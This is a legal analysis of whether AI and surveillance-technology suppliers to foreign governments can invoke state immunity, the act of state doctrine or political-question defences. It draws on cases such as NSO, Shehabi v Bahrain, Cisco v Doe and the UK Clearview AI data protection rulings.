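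In *Broidy Capital Management LLC v. Muzin* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the defendants' claim of immunity but did not rule out common-law immunity for private agents in general. According to Justia's summary, the court rejected the claim because Qatar had neither said that it ordered the conduct nor asked for the defendants to have immunity, and the State Department had not suggested immunity either.

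Under this approach, the supplier depends on its customer to come forward. To protect its developer, the ministry in country B would probably have to acknowledge in a foreign court that it ordered the surveillance of exiles. Governments seldom want to admit to secret operations, and none of NSO's customers came forward. A developer could ask for a promise of support in its contract, but enforcing the promise would mean revealing the operation.

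English courts are more generous to agents. In *Koo Golden East Mongolia v Bank of Nova Scotia* (2007), a company had deposited unrefined gold with Mongolia's central bank for safekeeping, and the central bank had sent some of it abroad. The company believed that a Canadian bullion bank now held the refined gold, and sued that bank's London branch. Everyone accepted that the central bank was immune. The Court of Appeal decided that the central bank had exercised sovereign authority in its dealings with the bullion bank, because it used those dealings to build up Mongolia's currency reserves. According to the Council of Europe's *KOO Golden East Mongolia v. Bank of Nova Scotia*, the rule that followed is that a claimant cannot obtain from a state's agent what it could not obtain from the state. The company therefore could not even get an order to disclose information.

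AI developers could cite the bullion bank case because the bank was a private business providing an ordinary banking service, but the Upper Tribunal read the case narrowly in the Clearview appeal. The judges explained that the bank was protected because it was the central bank's agent, and that nobody had shown them any authority for immunity where a private company serves a state independently, on a commercial basis.

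*Koo* may matter more for the records held by a developer that hosts its model than for the developer's conduct. The ministry's queries and the lists it receives are on the developer's servers, much as the gold was in the bullion bank's vault. If exiles asked an English court to order the developer to hand over these records, the ministry could object that they belong to it and the developer only keeps them on its behalf. The exiles would do better to sue over the developer's own decisions, such as selling the model to a ministry with a known record of abuse.

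### Developers that a state owns

A developer with a state as shareholder can also seek immunity on that basis, but the FSIA sets strict conditions. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), a suit by foreign farm workers over pesticide injuries, two chemical companies argued that they were instrumentalities of Israel, which had owned them through other companies. The US Supreme Court held that for a company to qualify through ownership, the state must itself own a majority of the shares on the day the claimant sues. A developer therefore does not qualify through its shareholders if they are private companies, or if the state holds its stake through a fund that is a separate company. It might still qualify as an organ of the state, for example if a government created it to do public research and closely supervises it.

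Even if country B bought the developer outright, an American court would not treat the developer as an instrumentality of B, because it was created under country A's law and the bar on companies created in a third country would apply. The developer could be an instrumentality of A if A owned it, but it would then have A's immunity rather than B's. That immunity would not cover the commercial sale of a model if the sale had the necessary link to the United States.

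In the UK, a state-owned company's immunity depends more on what it did than on who owns it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the state-owned Iraqi Airways flew Kuwait Airways' planes to Iraq on its government's orders and later used them in its own fleet. The House of Lords held in 1995 that the airline was immune for helping to seize the planes but not for using them afterwards. By the same logic, a state-owned developer could be immune for taking part in an intelligence operation but still be sued over how it sold or trained its model.

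### Engineers who take orders from the ministry

If the developer's staff operate the system, claimants might sue its engineers personally. The engineers could claim common-law immunity, which the Ninth Circuit ruled out for NSO, because *Samantar* left the immunity of individuals to common law. An engineer could argue that she ran searches on ministry officers' orders, as a ministry employee would have done.

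In the United States that would be a new claim. The immunity belongs to foreign officials, and in the Qatar case the D.C. Circuit refused it to private individuals whom no government had supported. An engineer seconded to the ministry, under its command and with its public backing, would have a stronger case than those defendants. In Britain, Lord Hoffmann wrote in the 2006 torture case that the state includes any individual representative acting in that capacity, so a seconded engineer seems to have a fairly good chance of immunity there.

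Immunity for the engineer would not necessarily protect her employer. The developer decided as a business to sign the contract, build the system and send its staff.

### Criminal charges and regulators' fines

In 2019, US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a bank controlled by the Turkish state, with helping Iran evade American sanctions. The bank claimed that the FSIA made it immune from prosecution. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the Act gives immunity only in civil cases and sent the case back for a decision under common law. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in 2024 that common law did not protect a state-owned company from prosecution for commercial conduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's further appeal in 2025.

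Turkey then used diplomacy to end the prosecution, after its bank had failed to do so in court. Under an agreement of March 2026, Halkbank promised to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to hire a compliance monitor, but the deal involved no payment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026). The judge dismissed the indictment on June 17. Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026) notes that the monitor had found no failure to comply. Prosecutors also told the court that dropping the charges served American foreign policy, including efforts to free hostages and end the conflict in Gaza, according to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026). No state owns a private developer, but a state that is an important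 customer might intervene for it in the same way.

Under the 2023 ruling, the FSIA does not govern prosecutions, so it cannot prevent a private supplier from claiming immunity in one. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about NSO therefore does not cover criminal cases, and a developer facing charges could still make NSO's common-law argument. That argument would have a poor chance, because American judges traditionally give weight to the executive's opinion on immunity, and in a prosecution the executive has brought the charges.

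State immunity may also protect a developer from a regulator's fine, even though both Acts grant immunity from the jurisdiction of the courts and a data protection regulator is not a court. Before the Upper Tribunal confirmed that the British regulator had the power to fine Clearview, it considered whether state immunity or a related principle protected the company, and found that none did. A regulator also usually needs a court if the company appeals or refuses to pay. A developer that was actually the state's agent could claim immunity at that point, so it would probably have about as much protection from a fine as from a lawsuit.

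### Suing the customer state

Exiles can also sue the government that spied on them, but British and American law now treat these suits differently. In Britain, section 5 of the State Immunity Act removes immunity for personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom," whether the act was sovereign or commercial.

The High Court applied section 5 to spyware in 2022, in a suit by Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London who accused Saudi Arabia of infecting his phones with Pegasus. Saudi Arabia argued that the section requires the whole wrong to take place in the UK. Mr Justice Julian Knowles disagreed, holding that because Parliament had written "an act", it was enough for one act in the UK to have contributed to the injury in more than a trivial way.

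The same judge then decided the dissidents' suit against Bahrain, which later reached the UK Supreme Court. Saeed Shehabi, a leader of the Bahraini opposition, has lived in Britain since 1973, and Moosa Mohammed, a photographer and activist, since 2006. Lord Lloyd-Jones, Lord Hamblen and Lady Simler (2026), in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, set out the two men's allegation that, from about September 2011, people acting for Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy, spyware that let its operators copy files, intercept messages and switch on microphones and cameras. The operators were probably outside the UK, and the server that controlled the spyware was in Bahrain. Both men allege that they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out in 2014. The courts assumed these facts so that they could decide immunity first, and no one has yet proved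 them at trial.

The Supreme Court ruled against Bahrain on July 27, 2026, by three votes to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain even if the hacker is elsewhere, and compared it to a foreign state causing an explosion with a remotely controlled drone. Bahrain relied on the European Convention on State Immunity, which the UK has joined and which removes immunity for such injuries only if the person who caused them was in the country. The majority answered that Parliament had known of this condition and deliberately left it out of section 5.

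Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the majority had confused acts with their effects. In his view, a person in Bahrain who types commands acts in Bahrain, even if a camera in London switches on a moment later. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the judgments (2026), he found no example of a state removing immunity where the foreign agent was outside the country, and he concluded that the ruling puts the UK in breach of international law. The majority thought the UK had at least a reasonable basis for its position, but did not finally decide what customary law requires. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) calls the decision controversial. Other countries' courts may well hesitate to follow it, given the narrow vote and the lack of precedent.

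American courts have ruled the other way on the same software. A Maryland resident using the name Kidane, an American citizen of Ethiopian origin, accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with FinSpy and recording his calls. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that the FSIA's exception for injuries applies only if the entire wrong happened in the United States. Ethiopia was immune because people abroad had planned the operation and programmed the spyware.

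Broidy's suit against Qatar itself also failed because the Ninth Circuit upheld Qatar's immunity from the hacking claims in 2020, according to Curtis' *The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Upholds Qatar’s Sovereign* (2021). So in California, a victim of foreign hacking may be able to sue the private supplier but probably not the government that used its product.

In Britain, when a customer state loses its immunity, its suppliers could lose theirs too. Under *Koo*, an agent's immunity comes from the state, so the agent should have none where section 5 removes the state's. Shehabi and Mohammed have sued Bahrain, and their law firm, Leigh Day (2026), describes the FinSpy software as German-made. If the two men had sued the manufacturer, it would have found it hard to claim immunity as Bahrain's agent.

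### The developer in country A

Suppose country C is the United States and the exiles there sue the developer. In California, the developer's immunity defense would fail however it supplied the model, because it is a private company outside the FSIA's definition. In a court bound by *Butters* or by the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the defense might succeed if the developer supplied a staffed system. The developer would need evidence that the ministry gave specific orders, and in the D.C. Circuit it would probably also need the ministry to confirm those orders.

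If C is the United Kingdom, the developer's position depends more on what it does for the ministry. With on-premises deployment, it sold a product and has no further role, so it has about the weakest claim a supplier could have to be the ministry's agent. With hosted access, its model helps to produce every list, but the developer is still an independent business that answers queries for a fee, and on the Upper Tribunal's reasoning such a business has no immunity. It could still resist an order to hand over the ministry's own records.

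Engineers running a staffed system could plausibly claim to be the ministry's agents, but whether that protects them would depend on how the ministry obtains its information. If they help it break into exiles' phones in Britain and an exile becomes ill as a result, section 5 removes the ministry's immunity and therefore theirs. Distress or loss of privacy without a recognised injury would not be enough. If the engineers only search travel records and public posts on computers in country B, an act in Britain is much harder to identify. The ministry would then probably keep its immunity, and its agents could share it.

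## Act of state: when courts decline to judge what a foreign government did

A developer that cannot share the ministry's immunity can still raise the act of state doctrine if the exiles can win only by proving that the ministry in country B acted unlawfully. Any defendant may raise it, so the developer doesn't have to prove that it was the ministry's agent, and the ministry doesn't have to come to court to support the developer.

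The act of state doctrine also gives defendants less protection than immunity does. The case continues, and the claimant can still win if the claim doesn't depend on the foreign act being invalid.

### The American test

The modern American doctrine comes from *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964). Cuba had expropriated a sugar company that Americans largely owned. An American broker with a contract to buy the company's sugar made a second contract with the Cuban government so that the cargo could leave Cuba. The broker then refused to pay the government, arguing that the expropriation violated international law, and a Cuban state bank sued in New York.

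The U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts must accept a foreign government's taking of property on its own territory, even if the taking breached customary international law. The rule applies only if the United States recognises the government and no treaty settles the point. The Court based the rule on the separation of powers, reasoning that judges who ruled on expropriations could hardly avoid conflict with the executive, which might be negotiating over the same property.

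Defendants took this to mean that courts should stay out of any case that might embarrass a foreign government. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *W. S. Kirkpatrick & Co., Inc. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp., International* (1990). An American company wanted a contract to build and equip a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base. It paid a 20% commission through a middleman, who passed the money to Nigerian officials as bribes, and won the contract. The company and its chairman pleaded guilty to American bribery charges, and a losing bidder sued for damages. The company objected that, to win, the bidder would have to prove that Nigerian officials had taken bribes, which would also show that the contract was unlawful.

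Justice Antonin Scalia held that this made no difference, because the bidder was not asking the court to set the contract aside. He wrote that act of state issues "only arise when a court must decide" what effect a foreign official act has. He rejected the more flexible test the US government wanted, under which courts could dismiss a future case that touched "national nerves". The policies behind the doctrine may be a reason not to apply it, he wrote, but they cannot extend it to cases in which nobody disputes the validity of an official act.

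Some limits of the doctrine remain unsettled. In 1976 the Supreme Court split four to four on whether to make an exception for commercial acts. The federal appeals court in New York lets the executive waive the doctrine in a particular case, a practice the Supreme Court has neither endorsed nor rejected. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, lower courts have held that acts of state do not include violations of *jus cogens*, the rules that bind every state without exception, such as the ban on torture.

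### The British rules

British judges disagree about how many rules their version of the act of state doctrine contains. *Belhaj v Straw* (2017) resembles a claim against a supplier because the claimants accused the defendants of helping other states. Abdul Hakim Belhaj, a Libyan opponent of Muammar Gaddafi, and his wife said British officials had helped arrange their seizure in Asia in 2004 and their transfer to Libya. Belhaj spent six years in prison there and said his jailers had tortured him.

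The UK Supreme Court let the claims go ahead, though the judges gave different reasons. Lord Neuberger sorted the older cases into four possible rules, which the UK Supreme Court's *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021) later took as its starting point:

1. Courts accept the effect of a foreign state's laws within its territory.
2. Courts accept the effect of its executive's acts within its territory.
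3. Courts do not rule on acts unsuited to a judge's decision, such as making war, signing treaties or conducting foreign affairs.
4. Possibly, courts do not investigate a foreign state's acts if the Foreign Office tells them that doing so would embarrass the British government.

The second rule is the relevant one for an arrest by country B's police. In *Belhaj*, Lord Mance would have limited it to property, if it existed at all. Lord Sumption strongly endorsed it and thought it covered even seizures with no legal basis, but he let the claims proceed under a public policy exception because they alleged torture and detention outside any legal process. Lord Neuberger left open whether British courts must accept an executive act that is unlawful under the foreign state's own law.

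The 2021 case resolved part of this question. Two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank claimed control of its reserves in London, including gold. Juan Guaidó, whom the UK recognised as interim president, had appointed one board, and the board loyal to Nicolás Maduro argued that the appointments broke Venezuelan law. According to Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board*, the judges unanimously held that English courts could not rule on that argument. An appointment is not a seizure of property, so the second rule must extend beyond property. But the Maduro board could rely on Venezuelan judgments striking down the appointments, if those judgments met the English conditions for recognition.

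The rule covers only acts within the foreign state's borders. The rule about foreign affairs has no such limit, so the British doctrine sometimes covers acts elsewhere. Courts can also refuse to apply the rule on public policy grounds. In 2002, in a later ruling on the dispute over Kuwait Airways' planes, the House of Lords refused to recognise the Iraqi decree that gave them to Iraqi Airways, because the decree was part of a flagrant breach of international law. In *Yukos Capital v Rosneft* (2012), the Court of Appeal adopted the limit from *Kirkpatrick*, so an English court may find that a foreign state did something if the court does not have to decide whether the act was lawful.

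### Two claims against the developer

Suppose country C requires developers to report serious incidents involving their models. The developer learns that people working for the ministry have used its lists to find and attack exiles in C, but doesn't report it, and C's regulator fines the developer. A court hearing the appeal has to decide what the law required, what the developer knew and whether it filed a report. It can do so without deciding whether anything the ministry did was valid. The evidence may embarrass country B, but the evidence of bribery in *Kirkpatrick* was just as embarrassing for Nigeria, and the act of state doctrine did not bar that case. The attacks also happened outside B's territory, so neither the American doctrine nor the British rule on executive acts would protect them.

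The regulator's position would be weaker if C's law required reports only of "unlawful" use by a customer, because the developer could argue that the court must first decide whether a foreign ministry broke the law. The legislature can avoid that argument by requiring reports of events, such as a death or an arrest. The developer might also argue that B's secrecy law forbade the report. A court could probably accept that law as valid in B and still fine the developer, since the doctrine does not give B's law priority in C.

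A claim that the developer helped the ministry detain someone is harder. Suppose an exile visits her family in B, and officers jail her for months because the model put her on a list. She returns to C and sues the developer for assisting an unlawful detention. Nobody is liable for assisting a lawful detention, so she has to prove that B's officers acted unlawfully in their own country.

If C is the United States, the developer would cite *Underhill v. Hernandez* (1897), in which an American sued a Venezuelan revolutionary commander for detaining him. The commander's side had since won, and the United States had recognised it as the government. The Supreme Court refused to judge his conduct. In *Kirkpatrick*, the Court treated this as a proper use of the doctrine, because ruling the detention wrongful would have denied legal effect to an official act. If the court hearing the exile's claim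 treats her detention the same way, it must presume the detention valid, and her claim fails because the developer assisted no wrong.

If her jailers tortured her, she can answer that torture is not an act of state. She can also try to base her case on the developer's own conduct. In a 1909 case, a company had allegedly induced Costa Rica to seize a rival's property. *Kirkpatrick* describes the rival as seeking damages from the private parties who procured the seizure, without trying to undo it, and holds that the doctrine does not cover such a case. By that logic, a claim that the developer carelessly sold a model that flags innocent people might not require the court to rule on the arrest. The developer would reply that a prisoner has no claim for damages unless the imprisonment was wrongful.

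In an English court, the exile would probably have to rely on the public policy exception, as Belhaj did. It should cover torture or secret imprisonment, but perhaps not an arrest that merely broke B's rules of procedure. If a court in B had already declared the detention unlawful, she might be able to use its judgment. She could also cite Lord Atkin, who suggested in 1933, without deciding the point, that when an individual defendant pleads a foreign state's orders, the court may be able to examine how far that state's authority extended.

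The act of state doctrine depends on what the ministry did, so it applies in much the same way whether the developer hosted the model or handed over the weights.

### Political questions and absent customers

American courts also refuse cases that raise a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. The best-known example involving a supplier is *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007). An Israeli military bulldozer had killed Rachel Corrie, an American protester, in Gaza in 2003. Her family and several Palestinian families sued the manufacturer, alleging that it knew the army would use its bulldozers to demolish homes unlawfully. The Ninth Circuit refused to hear the case. The US government had paid for the bulldozers as military aid, and the judges reasoned that they could not hold Caterpillar liable for the sales without questioning the government's decision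 to fund them.

The ruling would help a developer most if country A were the United States and had paid for the ministry's model. A developer that found its own customer and received no public money could not easily rely on it. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI coordinated with the US government, falls in between because officials supported the project, but a claim about how an Emirati agency used a model would not necessarily challenge their decision to support it.

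A supplier may also argue that the case cannot continue without its customer. Federal rules require a court to add an absent party if the court cannot otherwise give complete relief, or if the case might damage that party's interests. If immunity prevents the court from adding a foreign state, the judge must decide whether to dismiss the case. In *Republic of the Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), a dispute over assets of the former president Ferdinand Marcos, the Supreme Court ordered dismissal because the absent Philippine government had a serious claim to the same money. Dismissal over an absent party can leave the claimant with no court at all, unlike dismissal under forum non conveniens, which sends the claimant to a more suitable court abroad.

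NSO made this argument in California, saying that WhatsApp's suit could not proceed without the governments that used Pegasus. The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, rejected it in July 2020, holding that the court could give WhatsApp complete relief against NSO without those governments. NSO's appeal, which failed in 2021, concerned only immunity.

The Philippine case involved one sum of money that both sides claimed. An order that only stops a company's own conduct does not take anything that belongs to a state. Country B's ministry would have a stronger interest in a case about its own property, such as a request by the exiles that a court make the developer delete the ministry's stored records.

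### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The Falun Gong members who sued Cisco had a case much like the exile's, and they lost without any court deciding whether their allegations were true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out those allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). China outlawed Falun Gong organisations in 1999 and wanted a national system to track believers online, but its engineers lacked the expertise to build one. Cisco allegedly promised to tailor its technology to the crackdown, and its chief executive met China's president. In 2001, China chose Cisco to submit designs.

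The complaint alleges that engineers in the United States then built a system that analysed internet traffic to identify individual believers, and that staff in San Jose kept supporting and upgrading it. Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. The plaintiffs say that Chinese officials used the stored information, including details about relatives, to threaten prisoners into renouncing their faith. In the running example, this would be a customised system with continuing support from country A.

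A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2023. The appeals court applied a test from *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), which had let courts create rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute if the international rule was definite and widely accepted and creating the right was prudent. The court found that liability for aiding and abetting met both conditions. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, because the plaintiffs could not win without showing that the Chinese Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had violated international law. She warned that such a finding "could have serious ramifications" for relations with China.

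When the U.S. Supreme Court took the case in January 2026, it left out the question of whether a supplier is liable if it knows about the abuse or only if it intends to further it. In June the justices ruled six to three for Cisco on the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned mainly that cases under the statute inevitably affect foreign policy and that only Congress should create rights to sue. She wrote that courts must hold back if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want the remedy, and that in these cases there always is one. She left in place three claims that lawyers recognised when Congress passed the statute in 1789: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

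One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes an individual liable if he "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that this wording does not cover people who only assist in torture. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with that result, so only Sotomayor dissented on this point.

The decision did not rest on act of state or the political question doctrine. But it gives weight to the concern that a case might disturb foreign relations, which the court in *Kirkpatrick* had refused to treat as a defence. That concern now prevents courts from creating a right to sue over violations of international law, but not from applying a right that a legislature has created, such as the right to sue under the computer-crime statutes WhatsApp used against NSO.

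### What counts as helping

The ruling also leaves state tort law in place, and many American states hold people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to a wrongdoer. A federal terrorism case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), suggests how courts might apply such a rule to technology companies. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that expressly covers aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court required conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, and found none because the companies had offered the attackers the same service they offered everyone else.

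English law makes a similar distinction. In 1988 the House of Lords held that the electronics company Amstrad was not liable for selling twin-cassette recorders, although it knew that many buyers would use them to copy music illegally. A seller becomes jointly liable if it helps to carry out a wrong as part of a common design with the wrongdoer.

On both tests, liability depends heavily on how the developer supplies the system. A developer that sells the ministry a standard model for on-premises use resembles Amstrad, and one that provides an ordinary hosted account resembles Twitter, at least until it learns what the ministry is doing. Engineers who tune the system to find exiles and stay to run it come much closer to sharing a common design with the ministry. Supplying a staffed system therefore gives the developer its best claim to immunity, but also the greatest exposure to liability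 if that claim fails.

### Should courts leave these cases to governments?

Barrett acknowledges that these suits often involve "heinous and inhumane acts", but argues for restraint because even a suit against an American company requires judges to examine what a foreign government did. In her view, judges cannot weigh the diplomatic cost of such findings as well as Congress and the president can. The US government supported Cisco. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had filed a brief on Cisco's side, objected to letting activists impose "massive liability" on American firms for what others did abroad. The Cato Institute (2026) describes the litigation as a long campaign by academics and advocates to enlist federal courts against foreign abuses. The majority adds that many companies have paid large settlements under the statute, although few plaintiffs have won a final judgment.

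Sotomayor answers that courts should weigh the diplomatic risk case by case. She considered the risk small in this case because Congress and the State Department had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years, and the United States had sanctioned Chinese officials. China was not a defendant and filed no objection, though it had objected to an earlier suit against Chinese officials. Other governments have asked American courts to hear such cases, including the Philippines in litigation against the Marcos estate and Papua New Guinea in a case against the mining company Rio Tinto. She also disputes that the statute had led to a flood of lawsuits, citing a count of only 300 by 2022. She argues that liability for aiding abuses serves American foreign policy, relying on a brief from former US ambassadors-at-large for war crimes issues. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that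 David Scheffer, the first to hold that office, joined a brief for the plaintiffs.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco and Cimex* concludes that the ruling effectively overrules *Sosa*, so courts can no longer adopt Sotomayor's case-by-case approach under the statute unless Congress acts. Barrett's argument is persuasive for claims that require a court to judge a foreign state, but much less so for claims that a developer breached its own duties, which a court can decide without judging the state. Barrett also assumes that governments will deal with the cases that courts turn away. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, cites an Associated Press finding that American companies largely designed and built China's surveillance state, with encouragement from both Republican and Democratic administrations.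 Country A's government may likewise have promoted the sale that the exiles want to sue over.

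## Data protection law and the Clearview AI rulings

Data protection law places duties on whoever handles personal data, so a regulator can enforce it against a supplier without ruling on what the supplier's customer did. The UK's case against Clearview AI tests whether a regulator can do this when the customers are foreign governments. Clearview has argued since 2022 that the law does not apply to it, and no British tribunal has yet decided whether the company handled people's data lawfully.

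The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. The UK kept a version of it, the UK GDPR, when EU law stopped applying there at the end of 2020. Both regulate the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, sorting and searching it. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor processes it on a controller's behalf. The Clearview case involves both versions because the company was collecting pictures before and after the change, but the Upper Tribunal found no difference between the two laws that mattered to the appeal.

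### How the face database works

Clearview's programs copy photographs from public web pages that don't require a password. They also copy accompanying information, such as the page's address, the caption, and the name and description on a social media profile. Software discards pictures without faces and turns each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes its features. Similar faces have similar vectors, which the system stores close together. By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images, and one estimate put its growth at 75 million images a day.

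A police officer uploads a photograph of the person they want to identify. Clearview's system computes a vector for the face, compares it with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 similar pictures with links to the pages they came from. A coloured circle shows how similar each face is, and the officer decides whether it is the same person. Clearview keeps the uploaded photograph, but its employees cannot open it.

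When the British regulator acted, Clearview supplied only police and national security bodies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors. British customers had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and run 721 searches.

### From the fine to the Upper Tribunal's ruling

In 2021 the British rights group Privacy International and others complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* says that regulators in all five found the company's conduct illegal. The UK Information Commissioner issued two notices dated May 18, 2022, one fining Clearview £7,552,800 and the other ordering it to stop collecting UK residents' data from the internet and to delete what it held. The Commissioner found that Clearview had broken rules on when a company may process data, on biometric data, and on people's rights to see and erase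 data held about them.

Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Commissioner's decisions. In October 2023 the tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no power to issue the notices. It thought Clearview's work had a sufficient link to the UK, but that the GDPR excluded that work because Clearview's customers used the service only for policing and national security. The Commissioner appealed, which Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, called "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

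In October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal ruled for the Commissioner. They rejected only one of his four grounds of appeal, about the trial with British customers, because he had not pressed the point at the first hearing. Their ruling establishes that he had the power to issue the notices. The First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalty should stand.

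### When collecting pictures counts as monitoring

Article 3 sets the GDPR's territorial scope. Article 3(1) covers companies with an establishment, such as an office, in the territory, and Clearview had none in the UK. Article 3(2) covers foreign companies if their processing is "related to" offering goods or services to people in the territory or monitoring what they do there. The Commissioner relied on the monitoring provision, Article 3(2)(b).

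The GDPR doesn't define monitoring. Under Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its rules, the factors to consider are whether people "are tracked on the internet" and whether someone might later profile them, for example to predict their behaviour.

The First-tier Tribunal decided that a description of behaviour must include a verb for what the person is doing, so age or hair colour alone is not enough. Under that test, police monitor behaviour when they use search results to learn where a person was or whom the person knows. Clearview did not monitor behaviour itself, because it converted faces into numbers and sorted them, a mathematical exercise that showed nothing about what anyone did.

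The Upper Tribunal thought this left out most of what Clearview does, since Clearview also keeps the photographs and the text that came with them. The judges gave the example of an American man in the database. Clearview had pictures of him smoking, drinking, performing music, holding a large amount of cash, carrying a handgun, and with a child and a possible partner, as well as more than one police mugshot. All of this was searchable in the database before any customer had asked about him.

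Clearview replied that nobody at the company looks at the data, and that monitoring requires someone to examine or use it. The Commissioner's barrister answered that a hotel with a camera in its lobby is monitoring people once it records them, even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it makes the recording so that someone can watch it if needed. The judges agreed. Sorting its records by face rather than by behaviour did not help Clearview either, since anyone who wanted to follow what people do would also file the records by person.

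On this view, not all scraping is monitoring. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, looks at why a company collects the data and whether it plans to analyse or profile people. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case about American journalists who had written about a British-Israeli man, the Court of Appeal suggested that compiling data about someone might not be monitoring by itself. Clearview's activity counted as monitoring because the company also sorts the data and keeps it for customers who investigate people.

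### Supporting someone else's monitoring

The judges also held that the GDPR would cover Clearview even if only its customers did any monitoring. Article 3(2)(b) requires the company's processing to be related to monitoring but does not specify who must do the monitoring.

Clearview objected that "related to" also introduces the rule about offering goods and services, which it said applies only to the company making the offer. It argued that the monitoring rule should likewise apply only to whoever does the monitoring. The judges answered that "related to" means a connection in both rules, and that each rule specifies what the connection must be with. They also relied on an example from the Board's guidelines, in which an American company monitors the users of a health app in the EU and keeps their data with an American cloud provider. The guidelines treat the provider as covered too, although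 it only stores the data. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, conceded that on an ordinary reading of the words her client would be in "grave difficulty".

Clearview's database was unusually closely connected to its customers' monitoring. They could not have done the monitoring without the database, and the database had no other purpose. Clearview said it could not know what police did with their results. But its marketing presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them, so it knew in general what the service was for.

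The Commissioner also had to show a link to people in the UK. Each search compares the uploaded face with every stored vector, including those of UK residents. The First-tier Tribunal found it more likely than not that customers had monitored some of those residents, and the Upper Tribunal accepted this finding. Clearview argued that such a slight link should not make it subject to the whole GDPR. The judges treated this as an argument about whether the penalty was proportionate, which Clearview could make when the First-tier Tribunal reviews the notices.

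Another of Clearview's arguments would have helped any company that supplies a foreign government. Everyone agreed that the GDPR does not govern foreign police forces. Clearview said police monitoring therefore could not bring the supplier within the law. Proops called the Commissioner's position "jurisdictional hokey-cokey", because it seemed to bring back under territorial scope what the law had excluded under material scope. The judges replied that the police stay excluded. The Commissioner had issued the notices to Clearview, and nothing in Article 3 requires the GDPR to govern the customer's monitoring as well.

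### Three readings of one exclusion

Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR excludes from the regulation's material scope any processing done "in the course of" an activity that "falls outside the scope of Union law." The First-tier Tribunal applied these words to Clearview almost without explanation. The Upper Tribunal called the First-tier Tribunal's conclusion a non sequitur, because the reasons given for it concerned what Clearview's customers did, not what Clearview did.

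On appeal, Clearview, the Commissioner and Privacy International, which the judges had allowed to join the case, each read the exclusion differently.

| Who proposed it | What the exclusion covers | What keeps foreign governments outside the GDPR | Position of a private supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview | Processing by private companies that merges with a state's own work | International law and the limits of the EU's powers | Excluded |
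| The Commissioner | Matters that EU member states kept for themselves, and foreign states' activities | The exclusion, read in the light of comity | Covered, unless a comity rule protects it |
| Privacy International | Only matters that EU member states kept for themselves, such as national security | International law, without help from the exclusion | Covered, unless a comity rule protects it |

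The judges preferred Privacy International's reading, mainly because of three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. *Lindqvist* (2003) concerned a Swedish church worker who had put details of her colleagues on a website. The case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced. The directive had a similar exclusion, and the court held that it covered only activities of the state, such as defence and state security, and others of the same kind.

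*Schrems II* (2020) is closer to Clearview's situation. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained that the company's Irish subsidiary sent his data to its American parent, which had to make it available to US security agencies. The court held that the GDPR still applied to the transfer, whatever those agencies might do with the data. It added that the treaty clause that leaves national security to individual states applies only to EU member states.

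*Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (*Latvijas*, 2021) was about a Latvian law that let anyone look up a driver's penalty points. The court limited the exclusion to processing by state authorities to protect national security, or for activities in the same category. An activity did not qualify just because it was typical of a state, so the exclusion did not cover road safety. The ruling was only persuasive in the UK because it came after EU law had ceased to apply there, whereas the judges treated the other two rulings as binding.

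None of these cases involved a company selling to a foreign government. The American agencies in *Schrems II* were not Facebook's customers, whereas Clearview runs its service for police and security bodies. The judges acknowledged that no earlier ruling settled the question. They found some help in Clearview's own comparison of the EU to a members' club. They thought it would be odd for a club's rules to include a provision about people who had never joined.

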